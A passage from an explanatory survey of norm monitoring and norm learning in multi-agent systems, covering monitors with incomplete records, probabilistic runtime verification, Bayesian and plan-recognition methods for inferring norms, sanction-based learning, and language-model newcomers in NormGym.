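The verdict on r2, unlike the verdict on r3, depends on the assumption that every robot must move in every round, which Criado and Such adopt to keep the example simple. If robots could stand still, r2 might have stayed in office d, and the monitor would have to withhold its verdict on r2. The verdict on r3 would not change, because r3 must still have moved from e to a by some route.

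It is also odd to condemn r2, since it had no lawful move. Criado and Such reply that their method monitors compliance and does not determine who is responsible. They add that a case like this may arise because the norm is badly designed, or because the agent's own earlier actions left it no lawful move, as when a driver begins to overtake and can then finish only by speeding. An institution that sanctioned every violation it discovered would first have to investigate who was responsible.

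### What an incomplete record can prove

The monitor returns a verdict of violated, fulfilled or unknown, depending on whether it has seen or inferred the act that the norm requires or prohibits.

| What the monitor knows | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The act took place | Fulfilled | Violated |
| The act is not on record, and the monitor knows what every agent did | Violated | Fulfilled |
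| The act is not on record, and the monitor does not know what every agent did | Unknown | Unknown |

A monitor with gaps in its record can prove that an act took place if it observed the act, but it can't prove that an act never happened. It can therefore establish that an agent has fulfilled an obligation or violated a prohibition, but not that an agent has violated an obligation or complied with a prohibition. For example, if a robot had to visit office f and no camera recorded it arriving, it might have come through an unwatched corridor. Modgil and colleagues' monitor took the lack of a repair report as proof that there had been no repair, so it would report false violations in such a setting. Other things being equal, an institution with patchy sensors can enforce prohibitions more easily than obligations.

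Reconstruction reduces this difference. Once the monitor has worked out what every agent did, it can also establish that something did not happen.

Criado and Such's rule for absent acts is stricter than it needs to be. If only r2 has an obligation and the monitor sees r2 do something else, r2 has clearly failed to comply, because each robot performs one act at a time. But the rule returns "unknown" until the monitor has also accounted for every other robot. The monitor also applies a norm only when it is certain that the norm's condition held, so it would not accuse a robot of entering an occupied office if it didn't know whether the office was occupied.

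### Searching for the missing acts

Criado and Such offer two ways to reconstruct what the monitor missed. Exhaustive reconstruction (which they call "full") lists every combination of unseen acts that fits the known facts before and after them, then accepts only the acts that appear in every combination. Two combinations fit the robots' first round, and r3 went to a in both, while r2 went to a in one and to e in the other. The monitor can therefore be sure of r3's move but not r2's. As written, the method does not flag r2, although r2 breaks the norm in both combinations. A designer could easily add a test for violations that occur in every combination.

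Approximate reconstruction considers each unseen agent separately. If only one act is possible for an agent, the monitor concludes that the agent performed it. This may reveal new facts that rule out acts by others, so the monitor repeats the process until it learns nothing more. If an agent still has several possible acts and all of them are forbidden, the monitor reports a discovered violation, as it does for r2.

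The approximate method ignores constraints that link one agent's action to another's. Suppose a heavy desk takes two robots to lift, and r2 may have helped lift it. The exhaustive method would discard any combination in which r2 lifted the desk alone. The approximate method would keep lifting on r2's list of possible actions whether or not another robot could have helped, so it might fail to identify what r2 did. Because it tends to leave too many possibilities open, its errors are missed violations rather than false accusations.

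Its advantage is speed. Criado and Such say that the exhaustive method takes time of the order of |Ag|^(|D| × I) in the worst case. Here |Ag| is the number of agents, |D| is the number of types of action, and I is the largest number of ways to fill in the details of an action, such as which robot moves and where. But this formula has the base and the exponent the wrong way round. The search chooses an act for one unseen agent, then calls itself to deal with the agents that remain. At each level it has at most |D| × I acts to try, and it can go |Ag| levels deep, so the bound should be

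(|D| × I)^|Ag|.

For example, if one unseen agent has ten possible acts, the search has to try all ten. The corrected formula gives 10¹ = 10, but the printed one gives 1¹⁰ = 1.

The correction affects which systems the method can handle. Four unseen robots with 20 possible moves each allow 160,000 combinations, which is manageable, but 20 unseen robots with four moves each allow about 1.1 trillion. The main obstacle is therefore the number of unseen agents, more than the number of moves each can make. The approximate method's running time grows in proportion to |Ag|² × |D| × I, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the time if |D| and I stay fixed.

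### How much reconstruction recovers

Criado and Such tested both methods in simulations of the robot example. They generated buildings with random corridors and cameras, and let the robots move at random for 100 steps. They repeated this 100 times and compared their methods with an ordinary monitor that used only the acts it saw. Small buildings had 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots. Large ones had up to 500 offices and 250 robots, which was too many for the exhaustive method in most cases.

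The table shows the percentage of violations that each monitor detected. For the approximate method, the number after the plus sign is the percentage of violations that it discovered without identifying the act.

| Corridors with cameras | Small: ordinary | Small: exhaustive | Small: approximate | Large: ordinary | Large: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 | 11 | 14 + 9 |
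| 40% | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 | 31 | 40 + 12 |
| 60% | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 | 55 | 71 + 10 |
| 80% | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 | 78 | 91 + 4 |

In small buildings with few cameras, reconstruction roughly doubled the number of violations detected, and the approximate method did as well as the exhaustive one. Criado and Such attribute this to the simplicity of the example, which has one norm and no acts that depend on other agents.

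Reconstruction works by elimination, so it helps most when agents have few options. Another test in large buildings varied the number of corridors. With only as many corridors as offices, the approximate method identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% for the ordinary monitor. When a corridor connected every pair of offices, the approximate method identified 49% and discovered another 7%, compared with 42% for the ordinary monitor. Real offices have walls and few doors, which favours the method. It would probably recover much less on the internet, where almost any program can contact any other.

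A second set of simulations used randomly generated actions, obligations and prohibitions, some of which required several agents to act together. Here the exhaustive method had a clear advantage. When the monitor saw 40% of acts in groups of up to five agents, the exhaustive method detected 56% of violations, compared with 45% for the approximate method and 32% for the ordinary monitor.

The ordinary monitor detected 20% of violations in the small groups even when it saw none of the agents' actions. This was possible because it could always see when agents stood still, which they did only if they could do nothing else. When nobody could act, it had a complete record and could detect that the agents had failed in their obligations. In one setting, the approximate method identified 95% of fulfilled norms and discovered another 8%. These add up to more than 100%, so the "discovered" figures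 may include some double counting.

A more serious limitation is that the agents acted at random. A robot trying to break the norm undetected could choose unwatched corridors and then reappear on camera in a way that had several innocent explanations. Detection rates would then be lower, perhaps not much better than the ordinary monitor's. Criado later addressed a related problem in *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, where the monitor must also choose which of its limited resources to use.

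The simulations also gave the monitor a perfect description of what the agents could do. Criado and Such require that reconstruction never report a violation that did not happen, but this guarantee holds only if that description is accurate. If the map left out a corridor from office d to an empty office, the monitor would report a violation by r2 as certain and might be wrong. The tests measured how many violations each monitor detected, not how often a faulty description would lead to false accusations.

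### Accusing only when certain

Bulling, Alechina, Criado and their colleagues all design monitors that accuse someone only if every possibility consistent with the evidence involves a violation. This protects the innocent but can let many violators go. Suppose that the robots can stand still after all, and that a robot in r2's position does so on 1% of occasions. Out of 1,000 such occasions, 990 involve a violation. A monitor that requires certainty would accuse nobody and miss all 990. A monitor that accuses whenever the probability of a violation is above 95% would catch all 990 and wrongly accuse a robot on the other ten.

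Researchers in runtime verification, who check programs for faults while they run, have developed ways to calculate such probabilities. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats the whole field as reasoning from partial information. According to *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026), one of the earliest papers on the subject was by Stoller and colleagues. To save effort, they observed a program only part of the time, and they filled the gaps in the record using a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes a system by states that the observer cannot see directly, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state.

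In the robot example, the hidden states would be the robots' positions. Whenever a camera detected something, the monitor would update its estimate of where each robot was, just as the taxi monitor updated its estimate of an emergency. During a gap, it would rely on how often robots usually take each corridor. It would then calculate the probability that a robot had entered an occupied office. But according to *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), handling the gaps often took more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events themselves, which defeats the purpose of observing less.

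Probabilistic monitors can also learn from evidence that proves nothing by itself. If faulty behaviour makes some observations only slightly more common, the difference is hard to detect in a short record but may become unmistakable in a long one. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) describes a monitor that uses such differences. If the behaviour is faulty, it raises an alarm with probability 1, and usually soon, but it probably never raises one if the behaviour is correct. Not every system allows such a monitor, but a computer can check in polynomial time whether a given one does. This monitor has the opposite bias to Criado and Such's, since it eventually catches every fault but sometimes raises a false alarm.

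The better bias depends on what follows the verdict. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calls a monitor "cautious" if it overestimates risk. This suits a machine that can stop safely, because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than a crash. For a monitor whose verdicts lead to sanctions, caution usually means underestimating the chance of a violation, because a false alarm harms an innocent agent. A designer can also use two thresholds, as in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025), and treat the probabilities between them as inconclusive. This brings back the verdict "unknown", but only for cases that are really in doubt.

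A monitor that requires certainty needs only a model of what the agents could have done, but a probabilistic monitor also needs estimates of how often they do it. As in the taxi example, these rates are hard to measure and may shift once agents adapt to the monitor. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* partly addresses this by giving each transition probability an upper and a lower bound instead of an exact value. The monitor can then calculate the worst case within those bounds. But if the bounds are wide, the worst case for a suspect and the worst case for a potential victim may lead to different verdicts, and someone still has to decide which of them to protect.

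## Learning the norm from how others behave

The monitors described so far all start out knowing the norm they have to check. A newcomer to a group usually doesn't, so it has to work out the norms from what the members do. This is circular, because the newcomer needs to know the norms to recognise violations, but has to learn them from behaviour that may include violations.

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) imagine a visitor to a foreign cafeteria that has a tray-return station but no signs. One diner carries a tray across the room to return it, and another leaves without returning theirs. The second diner may have broken a norm of returning trays, or there may be no such norm and the first diner was just being helpful. The visitor can't tell which is true from these two acts without also assuming something about what diners want,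 what else they could have done, or how often people there break norms.

### Comparing what agents did with what they could have done

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, look for norms in the options that agents pass up. Their method, which they first presented in 2013, assumes that the observer knows every plan the agents could have used and that nobody breaks a norm. The observer watches agents complete tasks, such as journeys, and does the following for each one:

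1. It works out the agent's plan and goal from the sequence of actions, much as a parser works out the grammar of a sentence from its words.
2. It lists every other plan that would have reached the same goal from the same starting point.
3. It records everything the agent did, and every state the agent passed through, as possibly obligatory and definitely not prohibited.
4. It records everything that appears only in the other plans as possibly prohibited.

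Over many tasks of the same kind, the learner keeps a possible obligation only if every agent fulfilled it, and a possible prohibition only if no agent did the act.

One of their examples is a ban on passing through London on any journey. Suppose travellers from Aberdeen to Paris can change planes in London, Amsterdam or Dublin. The first traveller goes through Amsterdam, so the observer notes a possible duty to pass through Amsterdam and possible bans on London and Dublin. The second goes through Dublin, which rules out both the duty and the ban on Dublin. The remaining candidate, the ban on London, becomes more credible with each traveller who avoids the city.

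If London and Amsterdam were the only options, the observer could not tell a ban on London from a duty to go through Amsterdam, because both norms would allow the same journeys. They would differ only if there were another route, such as one through Dublin, which the ban would allow and the duty would forbid.

The method's main advantage is that it can find prohibitions that everybody obeys. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, reviews techniques for extracting norms and notes that those based on observation may struggle with prohibitions when all agents comply, because there are no violations to detect. Oren and Meneguzzi's observer can learn without violations, from the absence of an act that would have served the agent's goal.

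Oren and Meneguzzi's method also infers norms that don't exist. If two bans close the only routes to a place, the observer will conclude that the place is off limits too. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this harmless in practice, since no agent that obeys the bans could get there anyway. They are less sure how to interpret the many obligations that the method reports. Some may be conventions, but agents may also follow a route because it is the only one or the best one.

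### Allowing for violations

If a single traveller breaks the rule and changes planes in London, the basic method permanently removes the ban from its list. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore offer a second version, which counts the evidence for and against each candidate norm and accepts the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Neither version uses violation signals such as a fine or a scolding. Earlier methods relied on these signals, so they had little to learn from in groups where most agents complied.

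The second version appears to contain a mistake. Its printed instructions raise the count for an obligation whenever an agent does the act, but never raise the count against it. Suppose eight travellers reach Paris through Amsterdam and two through Dublin. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would still report an obligation to pass through Amsterdam.

Oren and Meneguzzi describe only an unpublished trial of a simpler version of their method, on a simulated road network. The method identified the norms when all drivers complied, but reported many false obligations when it had seen few journeys. They later worked with Cranefield and colleagues on a more demanding test, reported in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016). Simulated agents travelled through a random network of 35 points under seven norms, and a learner watched up to 20 journeys. The researchers measured precision,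 here the share of the learner's own planned journeys that complied with the true norms, and recall, the share of compliant journeys that the learner considered allowed.

When violations were rare, the plan-recognition method had a precision of 60% and a recall of 11% after one journey. From the fifth journey on, both were zero, whether violations were rare or common. The method had inferred so many norms that it rejected every lawful journey. The missing count may partly explain this. The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair, because Cranefield and colleagues wrote the test norms in their own method's notation.

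That method compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. It assumes that an agent first decides whether to comply, then picks at random from the routes that this decision leaves open. Suppose again that there are three routes to Paris, and that agents comply 99% of the time. A traveller who avoids London makes the ban about 1.5 times more likely relative to no norm, whereas one who goes through London makes it 100 times less likely. It would take 12 more travellers avoiding the city to offset that one violation.

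After 20 journeys with rare violations, this learner reached a precision of 65% and a recall of 96%. When agents ignored the norms entirely, it still reached 57% and 74%, but only because it could also see sanctions. About a third of its planned journeys would have broken a norm, so these results aren't good enough for a newcomer trying to avoid violations.

### One act, two verdicts

An invented example shows how the circularity affects a verdict. An observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a group prohibits some profitable act. Each agent avoids the act with probability 0.95 if the prohibition exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. The observer sees three agents avoid the act and then sees a fourth do it.

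| What the observer has seen | Belief that the prohibition exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One agent avoids the act | 14% |
| A second avoids it | 35% |
| A third avoids it | 63% |
| A fourth does it | 11% |

Each avoidance multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.2. After three of them, the odds are

(5 / 95) × (0.95 / 0.3)³ ≈ 1.67,

which is a probability of 63%. The fourth agent's act multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.7, because only 5% of agents would do it if the prohibition existed, compared with 70% if it didn't. That brings the probability down to 11%.

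An observer who settled on the norm after the third avoidance would call the fourth agent a violator. One who kept updating would put the chance that the norm exists, and therefore that the fourth agent violated it, at 11%. An observer who also kept updating but started out 95% sure of the norm would be 98% sure after the same four events, and would almost certainly condemn the fourth agent. The last two observers disagree only because they started with different beliefs about whether the norm exists.

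The verdict also depends on how often the observer expects violations. If only 70% of agents avoided the act under the prohibition, three avoidances would raise the observer's belief in the prohibition to 40%, and the fourth agent's act would lower it to 22%. An observer who expects more violations loses less confidence in the norm after each one, but also gains less from each act of apparent compliance. Measuring the true rate of violation requires already knowing the norm.

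*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) avoids this problem by telling the observer the rate. The observer watches a simulated robot arm move coloured blocks between three zones, and searches an unlimited language of possible norms instead of a fixed list. The true norm required the robot, after putting a red block in zone 1, to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3.

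The search found this norm or an equivalent one when the robot ignored it on no more than about a quarter of its runs. Above that rate, "no norm" sometimes explained the robot's behaviour better, even though the norm existed and the observer knew exactly how often the robot disregarded it. This was partly because the observer gave "no norm" a prior probability of one half. The result suggests that a norm can exist but be ignored too often for an outsider to detect it from behaviour alone.

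Two norms may be equivalent only for the objects currently present. If the only green block on the table is square, a ban on putting green blocks in zone 1 has the same effect as a ban on putting green squares there. An observer that learned the wrong norm would make no mistakes until somebody added a green triangle.

### Assuming that everyone shares the norms

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) adds an assumption that lets an observer pool evidence from a group. Each agent assumes that all the others know the same norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. If several agents with different interests all pass up the same act even though it would benefit them, a shared norm against it would explain why.

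A Markov game is a model in which several agents act in turn or at once, their actions change the state of the world, and each agent receives rewards. Oldenburg and Tan's norm-augmented version gives each agent a degree of belief in every possible norm and a cost for breaking norms that it believes in. The agent's reward for an act becomes

its own gain − the sum, over every norm the act breaks, of (belief in the norm × cost of breaking it).

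An agent that is 50% sure of a norm therefore treats breaking it as half as bad as it would if it were certain. In the experiments, agents simplified this by fully obeying some norms and ignoring the rest. An agent either obeyed every norm it was at least 95% sure of, or drew a random set of norms to obey for a while, with the norms it considered more likely being drawn more often.

The observer updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule:

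new belief in a norm ∝ old belief × probability of what the others did if the norm exists.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probabilities 0.95 and 0.3 were made up for the example, but Oldenburg and Tan's observer calculates such probabilities from how valuable each act would be to the other agent with and without the norm. It assumes that the agent chooses an act with probability proportional to e raised to the act's value. Suppose that taking a neighbour's apple is worth 1, walking past is worth 0, and a norm against taking the apple lowers the value of taking it by 1. Without the norm, the agent walks past 27% of the time. With it, the two options are worth the same, so the agent walks past 50% of the time. Seeing the agent walk past once therefore nearly doubles the observer's odds that the norm exists.

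In principle, the observer should compare whole sets of norms, but there are far too many possible sets, so it updates its belief about each norm separately, as if no others existed.

The agents lived in a simulated world with apple orchards, private territories and a river that grew dirtier unless somebody cleaned it. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A learner watched them for 300 steps, starting with a 5% belief that each of 68 candidate norms was in force.

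It learned most of the five norms within those 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error had needed millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner, where the learner's belief that the duty existed reached only 40%. Farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the learner counted these failures as evidence against the duty. A monitor with that belief would excuse farmers who could have paid but chose not to.

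The learner was fast, but it acquired many false norms. On average, it ended with 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had acquired were real. These averages imply that it believed in about 13 norms, about nine of which did not exist. It still acquired about nine false norms when the experienced agents followed only one norm, so most of the errors seem to have come from the world and the method, not from misreading the real norms.

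Oldenburg and Tan found two causes. First, the learner mistook coincidences for prohibitions. For instance, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty and so nobody ever moved in those conditions. Second, it learned several versions of the same norm with different thresholds, because it updated each norm separately, without taking into account that one version already explained the behaviour.

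### Newcomers and stability

In a second experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since newcomers could learn it from everyone around them. Obligations tended to die out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, with two agents per role, so a newcomer might have a single older agent to learn from. These agents also redrew the set of norms they obeyed every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left newcomers with even less to observe. An observer that arrived after the obligations had died out could not have learned from the group's behavior that they had ever existed.

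Oldenburg and Tan also put three learners together with no experienced agents or established norms, and the learners still converged on a shared set of norms. When one tried out a candidate norm, the others took its behaviour as evidence that the norm existed and began to comply too. Many of the resulting norms were useless. In what appear to be six of the 13 runs, agents came to believe that nobody may move while facing east. Assuming that norms are shared can therefore lead agents to share them, and a newcomer who moved while facing east would then seem to be breaking a norm, even though that norm began as a misunderstanding.

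Norms could last without sanctions in these simulations because Oldenburg and Tan built a motive to comply into the agents. The results show that agents with this motive can learn which norms to follow, but they don't show that a norm would last among agents whose only goal is to get apples.

### What else looks like a norm

Agents can behave alike for several other reasons, including shared self-interest. If everybody avoids a road because it is full of potholes, an observer who doesn't know about the potholes may infer a ban. In the invented example, suppose the act is so risky that 90% of agents would avoid it even without a norm. Three avoidances should then raise the belief in a norm from 5% to only about 6%, but an observer who still assumed 30% would arrive at 63%. Oren and Meneguzzi deal with this by assuming that everyone knows the natural drawbacks and benefits of actions, but a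 newcomer to a strange place may not know them.

Habit can also explain why someone avoids an act. The calculation treated the three avoidances as independent, which is reasonable for three strangers. If they all came from one person, and 30% of people avoid the act every time out of personal taste, the second and third would add almost nothing, and the belief that a norm exists should stay near 14%. Tan and Ong similarly distinguish desires, which belong to individuals, from norms, which belong to groups, so that evidence builds up across people for a norm but not for a desire. Alcaraz finds that telling a personal norm from a group norm by watching a single agent is still an open problem.

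Tan and Ong also tested whether people reason like this, by asking 200 Americans about tray-returning and littering. Participants thought that a diner who didn't want to return a tray was more likely to return it if there was a norm, so they treated norms and desires as separate influences. They became less confident in the norm after learning that a diner had left a tray behind, and more confident again if an onlooker asked the diner to return it. In the tray story, the predictions of a model with norms but no desires had a correlation of only 0.38 with participants' conclusions. Models that included both reached 0.94 to 0.98, but a model with desires alone also reached 0.94. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people take desires into account than that they use any particular theory of norms.

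An observer can draw the wrong conclusion when other agents act out of ignorance. An agent that has never heard of a profitable act will seem to be obeying a ban on it, and if an agent breaks a ban it doesn't know about, its behavior will suggest that no ban exists. Oldenburg and Tan have their observers assume that everyone else already knows the norms. They admit that this may be false, but it means the observers don't have to estimate what each agent believes about the norms. The assumption is riskiest in a group with many newcomers, because an observer will treat their mistakes as the choices of agents who know the norms.

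Finally, an observer may be watching two groups without realising it. Suppose four agents belong to a group with the prohibition and four to a group without it. Using the earlier probabilities, about five of the eight will avoid the act and three will do it. An observer who pools them will lower its belief in the norm from 5% to 0.6%, and will then excuse real violators in the first group. Oldenburg and Tan's norms can depend on an agent's role, but only because the agent's appearance shows its role. Alcaraz describes methods that look for hidden subgroups by clustering agents by behaviour or movement. These methods face the same circularity, because a cluster of agents who all do the forbidden act could be a separate community or a set of violators within the same one.

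### What language models learn by watching

Language models could in principle do without a list of candidate norms or plans, because they can put a hypothesis into words and revise it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer among agents that debated exam questions. The other agents shared their reasoning only with those that followed an arbitrary norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer given only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it ran on a strong model.

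The newcomer did much better when a separate module studied the others' messages and edited the newcomer's own to match, though results varied widely between norms and models. One version of the module first wrote down the rule it had inferred, while another only imitated the examples. Some of the improvement therefore came from imitation, and the modules also copied irrelevant habits.

*NormGym* shows more clearly which evidence models use. A newcomer had 200 steps to work out one of 50 hidden norms, and stated its current belief in words at every step. It then had to complete new tasks without further learning. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55% of test episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 91%, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. The models applied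 what they had learned fairly well in unfamiliar surroundings, where Claude Opus 5 still scored 51%.

The models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw agents break this supposed rule in 173 moves without being punished, and changed its mind only when it was penalized itself. In the invented example, a single contrary act cut the observer's belief from 63% to 11%. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with learning from their own mistakes.

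*NormGym* also tried to train the ability directly, by fine-tuning a small model to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. The model's success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from 0% to 14%, but it still hardly ever revised its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might respond better to the same training. Until one does, a language model that joins an unfamiliar group will probably have to break some of the group's norms to learn them.

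## Learning the norm from what is punished

Seeing an act sanctioned is more direct evidence of a norm than seeing someone avoid it, because a sanction shows that somebody disapproved. In *NormGym*, language models corrected their beliefs about a hidden norm mostly after being penalized. Cranefield and colleagues' learner could detect norms that every agent ignored, but only because it also saw sanctions. How much a newcomer can learn this way depends on how a group decides what to punish and how reliably its members punish it.

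### Norms as shared classifications

Much of the research on this question builds on a theory published in 2012 by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that calls for normatively competent agents, restates it. The theory starts from a classification that labels each act as punishable or not. Norms result when members of a group reliably punish the acts labeled punishable.

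Punishment by third parties, who were not themselves harmed, is better evidence of what the group as a whole prohibits than retaliation by the victim. It includes mockery, criticism, refusing to cooperate and ostracism. A victim who retaliates may be following only a private sense of right and wrong. Retaliation becomes better evidence if bystanders tolerate it against some acts and not others.

Some groups have a court or legislature that announces which acts break the rules. In other groups the rules are entirely implicit, and an outsider has to infer them from what people do and punish, or ask them. A court or legislature can settle ambiguous cases, but it coordinates punishment only if members act on what it announces. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this requires the institution to be stable, general, clear and neutral, because people need to predict what others will punish.

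The theory is less settled on why anyone would punish others when doing so leaves them worse off. People may have an innate desire to punish, they may fear being punished if they don't, or they may want to show that they still support the group's rules. In the simulations below, the designers mostly avoid this question by building in a motive.

On this account, a written rule that nobody enforces doesn't determine whether an act breaks a norm. A monitor that judges by the rulebook and a newcomer that learns from sanctions could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same act, even if both interpret their evidence correctly.

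The essay also offers a way to measure normative competence, the ability to learn from sanctions and adjust to them. An agent is competent to within ε if its average payoff, across the groups it might join, is no more than ε below that of an agent who already knew the norms. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, ε can't be zero. With ten such rules, a newcomer would incur ten penalties that an informed agent avoids. A newcomer that can learn from the sanctions others incur can avoid these penalties too.

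### How much one sanction tells an observer

In the earlier invented example, three agents avoided a profitable act and a fourth did it, which left an observer 11% sure that the group prohibited it. Suppose an onlooker then scolds the fourth agent. If the prohibition exists, onlookers scold 60% of violations. If it doesn't, they scold 2% of such acts for some unrelated reason. The scolding multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 0.60 / 0.02, or 30:

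0.119 × 30 ≈ 3.6,

which is a probability of 78%. The fourth agent's act was strong evidence against the norm, but the response to it more than makes up for that.

The observer learns less if nobody reacts. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.40 / 0.98, which lowers the belief from 11% to 5%. If onlookers scolded only 10% of violations, silence would lower it only to 10%, because most violations would go unpunished anyway. A scolding would still raise it to 37%. An observer can therefore still learn from sanctions in a group that seldom enforces its norms, but it learns almost nothing when nobody reacts.

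Mistaken punishment also weakens the evidence. If onlookers scolded 20% of harmless acts, a scolding would raise the belief to only 26%, even if they still scolded 60% of violations. Onlookers may scold a harmless act because they misunderstood what happened or were lied to about it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes a more ordinary cause. Unfamiliar behaviour tends to make people uncomfortable and so less friendly. This is a problem for newcomers, whose behaviour is likely to be unfamiliar even when it breaks no norm.

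These rates also differ between groups. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the informal rules about enforcement "metanorms" and notes that they vary substantially across societies. An observer from a place where people complain often would underestimate the significance of a complaint in a place where people rarely complain.

Even a reliable sanction may not reveal which act provoked it. Suppose a newcomer sends a message with five unusual features, one of which is forbidden, and the group punishes the newcomer by not replying. If the features are equally suspect, each has a 20% chance of being the cause. By removing some of them and seeing whether the group replies, the newcomer could identify the forbidden one in at most three more messages, but some of these might bring further sanctions. An explanation from the group would make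 these tests unnecessary. *Punish and Voice*, which studied people and simulated agents deciding whether to contribute to a common pot, found that punishment raised cooperation more effectively when it came with a message about the norm.

Exclusion is especially hard to interpret because a group that ignores a newcomer might be punishing it or might be busy. Exclusion may also prevent the newcomer from observing the group and learning why it was excluded. Finally, a norm that everyone obeys produces no sanctions, so an observer that arrives after everyone has begun to obey it has to rely on the methods of the last section.

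### An agent that learns from everyone's sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces agents that learn from punishments anywhere in the group. The agents live in a grid world and can punish each other with a "zapping" beam. Whenever one agent has another within range, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired, then shares the record with every agent.

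Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a single image of the scene and estimates the probability p that the group would punish the agent in view. For each record, training reduces the loss

−z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p),

where z is 1 if the agent in range got zapped and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 90% costs about 0.1 if a zap followed and 2.3 if none did, so the classifier pays heavily for being confident and wrong. An opportunity that nobody takes counts as approval, although the other agent may simply have been busy eating.

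The agents also have an incentive to punish what the group punishes. An agent gains a small internal reward for zapping someone when its classifier puts the probability of punishment at 50% or more, and loses twice as much for zapping someone when the classifier puts it lower. Agents get no direct reward for complying, but they learn to comply because being zapped is penalized. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and temporarily removes the agent from the game.

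Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games that require a group to agree on a goal and share the work:

- In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone benefits if the group settles on one colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant.
- In Clean Up, agents remove two kinds of pollution from a river. Apples grow faster when one kind greatly outweighs the other, so the group has to agree on which kind to clean. Agents would rather pick apples than clean.

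In both games, an agent takes on the colour of the work it did most recently, and eating can turn it grey. Other agents can therefore recognise free riders even if they did not see them eat.

Groups with the classifier and the motive did better than groups of ordinary learning agents in both games. In the berry game, the leading colour made up more than half of all berries on average, and the agents earned more even after subtracting losses from punishment. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped. Agents that ate without planting, or planted the wrong colour, became more likely to be zapped than those that planted the leading one.

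The resulting norms were partly accidental. If agents happened to plant blue berries early on and zap those who didn't plant, the classifiers learned that pattern and the motive reinforced it. Some groups ended up planting blue berries even though no agent preferred them. The classifiers were accurate partly because agents punished according to the classifiers' predictions, and those punishments were then used to check the predictions.

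In Clean Up, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from sanctions they observed themselves. These agents did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with access to all the records. Agents whose classifiers never stopped learning improved quickly and then got worse, so in the main experiments the classifiers stopped learning after 50 million steps. The agents may have got worse because, once they had given up a forbidden act, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as forbidden. A monitor that learns from sanctions could have the same problem when its norms are being followed.

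The main comparison removed the classifier and the motive together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The colour changes also made judging much easier than usual, since one image showed what an agent had recently done. A classifier that sees a single frame could not judge whether someone had kept a promise.

### What silly rules reveal

Groups enforce many rules that don't seem to protect anyone. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to others, and "important" if it does. By this definition, a speed limit is important and a dress code is silly, even if the dress code matters a lot to the people who follow it.

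One example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. One man makes very long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. The mockery is better evidence of a rule than the uniformity of everyone else's arrows, which might be only habit.

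Silly rules can help members find out whether their group enforces its rules. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, each interaction involves a possible victim, a bystander and an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider complies only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 point otherwise. A silly rule has no effect on the victim's points. Members can leave at any time for a payoff of zero, so the group is worth staying in only if more than half of the bystanders punish violations.

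A member doesn't know this share, and estimates it from experience as

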